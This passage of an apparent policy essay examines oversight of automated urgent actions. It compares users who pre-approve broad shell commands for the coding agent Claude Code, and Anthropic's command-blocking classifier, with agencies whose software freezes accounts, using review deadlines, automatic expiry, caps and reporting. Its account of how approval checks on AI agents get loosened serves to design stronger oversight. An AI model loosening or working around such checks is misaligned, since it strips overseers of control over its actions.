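Many of the remaining users had written themselves exemptions. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users had created a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic says 5% allowed every command and another 43% had rules that were almost as broad, such as one allowing any command that begins with "python". That rule is broad because Python can delete files or send them to a stranger as easily as the shell can. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only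 of those with rules, so the share of users who had approved practically everything in advance was either about 48% or about 24%. The share with rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

This is close to what the dilemma predicts. But some of these users may have been working in a disposable test environment, where skipping approval is sensible. They were also mostly risking their own work, so they had a reason to keep the prompts if they thought them useful. An agency that freezes accounts has less reason to keep them, because its staff deal with the prompts while customers suffer from the mistakes. An agency can stop its staff from changing the setting, though, whereas people who use a coding agent at home can change it as they like.

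The automatic classifier that Anthropic has since made the default ignores rules as broad as the Python one. According to Anthropic's customer story, the software company Gusto adopted the classifier because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to skip checks altogether. The classifier has blocked at least one command in about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May. Anthropic sells the product, and its story doesn't show how many of those blocks were right. Still, a less strict check can easily protect more if people would turn a stricter one off.

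A hospital could prevent an emergency switch like the one in the Dordogne from suspending approval permanently by having the suspension expire after four hours unless someone outside the security team renews it. Leaving approval off would then take more effort than restoring it.

### Keeping an exception narrow

Most legal safeguards for urgent acts date from when officials carried out such acts one at a time. Suppose an agency's software may freeze accounts without approval during a wave of fraud, and it freezes 500 an hour. The agency has 30 reviewers on duty who each take half an hour per case, so together they review 60 an hour.

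A short deadline limits how many people are waiting for a decision. Up to 500 unconfirmed freezes can be in force at once if the deadline is one hour, 12,000 if it is 24 hours, and 84,000 if it is seven days. But the agency would need 250 reviewers on duty to keep up, whichever deadline it chose. With only 30, about 88% of freezes would reach the deadline without a review.

What happens when a review deadline is missed matters more than how long the deadline is. If unreviewed freezes continue, the exception has become the normal procedure. If they expire automatically, both honest customers and thieves regain access to their accounts. The agency can at least review the largest sums first, and a day's freeze may give a victim's bank time to reclaim the money. Automatic expiry works as well for 10,000 accounts as for one, because the software can release them all in seconds.

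After-the-fact review works much less well when the act has effects outside the computer. Police can delete the scans from an unlawful use of face recognition, but this doesn't undo an arrest that followed from a match. Deletion also doesn't help people who stayed away from a protest because of the cameras, a harm that the Future of Privacy Forum discusses.

Losing the evidence is a strong deterrent when officials want a conviction, though FISA has a narrow exception that allows the use of unapproved information when someone's life is in danger. It deters police much less when they want to prevent an attack or find a missing child, and it has almost no effect on a bank, which doesn't freeze accounts to gather evidence. For banks, a closer equivalent would be a fixed payment to the customer for each freeze that is refused approval, so 5,000 mistakes would cost the bank 5,000 times as much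 as one. The payment has to be more than the bank gains from a wrongful freeze, but small enough that the bank still stops real thefts.

When a court doesn't approve emergency surveillance, FISA also normally requires the judge to notify any American named in the application. An agency could send such notices automatically, and recipients could then claim for losses the reviewer doesn't know about, such as a missed rent payment.

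Counts are easy to publish when software logs every act as it happens. They need to show urgent and ordinary acts separately, along with how many urgent ones the reviewers refused and how many expired without a review. Otherwise an agency could report that its reviewers confirmed 95% of the freezes they examined, even if they examined hardly any. Reports also need to be prompt. Italy's June draft let a court delay the police's notice to the privacy authority by three months, then by another three, and let the police combine notices about similar uses. In six months, a program that freezes 500 accounts an hour would freeze more than two million.

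A cap is the only one of these safeguards that stops the acts themselves. The agency could limit the software to 600 unconfirmed freezes at a time. If the software made 500 freezes an hour and staff reviewed 60, it would reach the limit in about 82 minutes. After that, it could make a new freeze only when a reviewer cleared an earlier one. During a real wave of fraud this would let many thieves escape, so a named official should be able to raise the cap for a few hours, provided they explain why in public afterwards.

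Claude Code has a different kind of limit. If the classifier blocks three commands in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user. An agency could likewise withdraw its software's permission to act first after reviewers had refused twenty freezes in a day. Suppose half of the freezes are wrong. Reviewers who catch half of the mistakes would reach twenty refusals after about 80 cases, which would take 80 minutes. If they catch only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, they would need about 294 cases and nearly five hours. By then the software would have frozen about 2,450 accounts without the cap, and about 900 with it.
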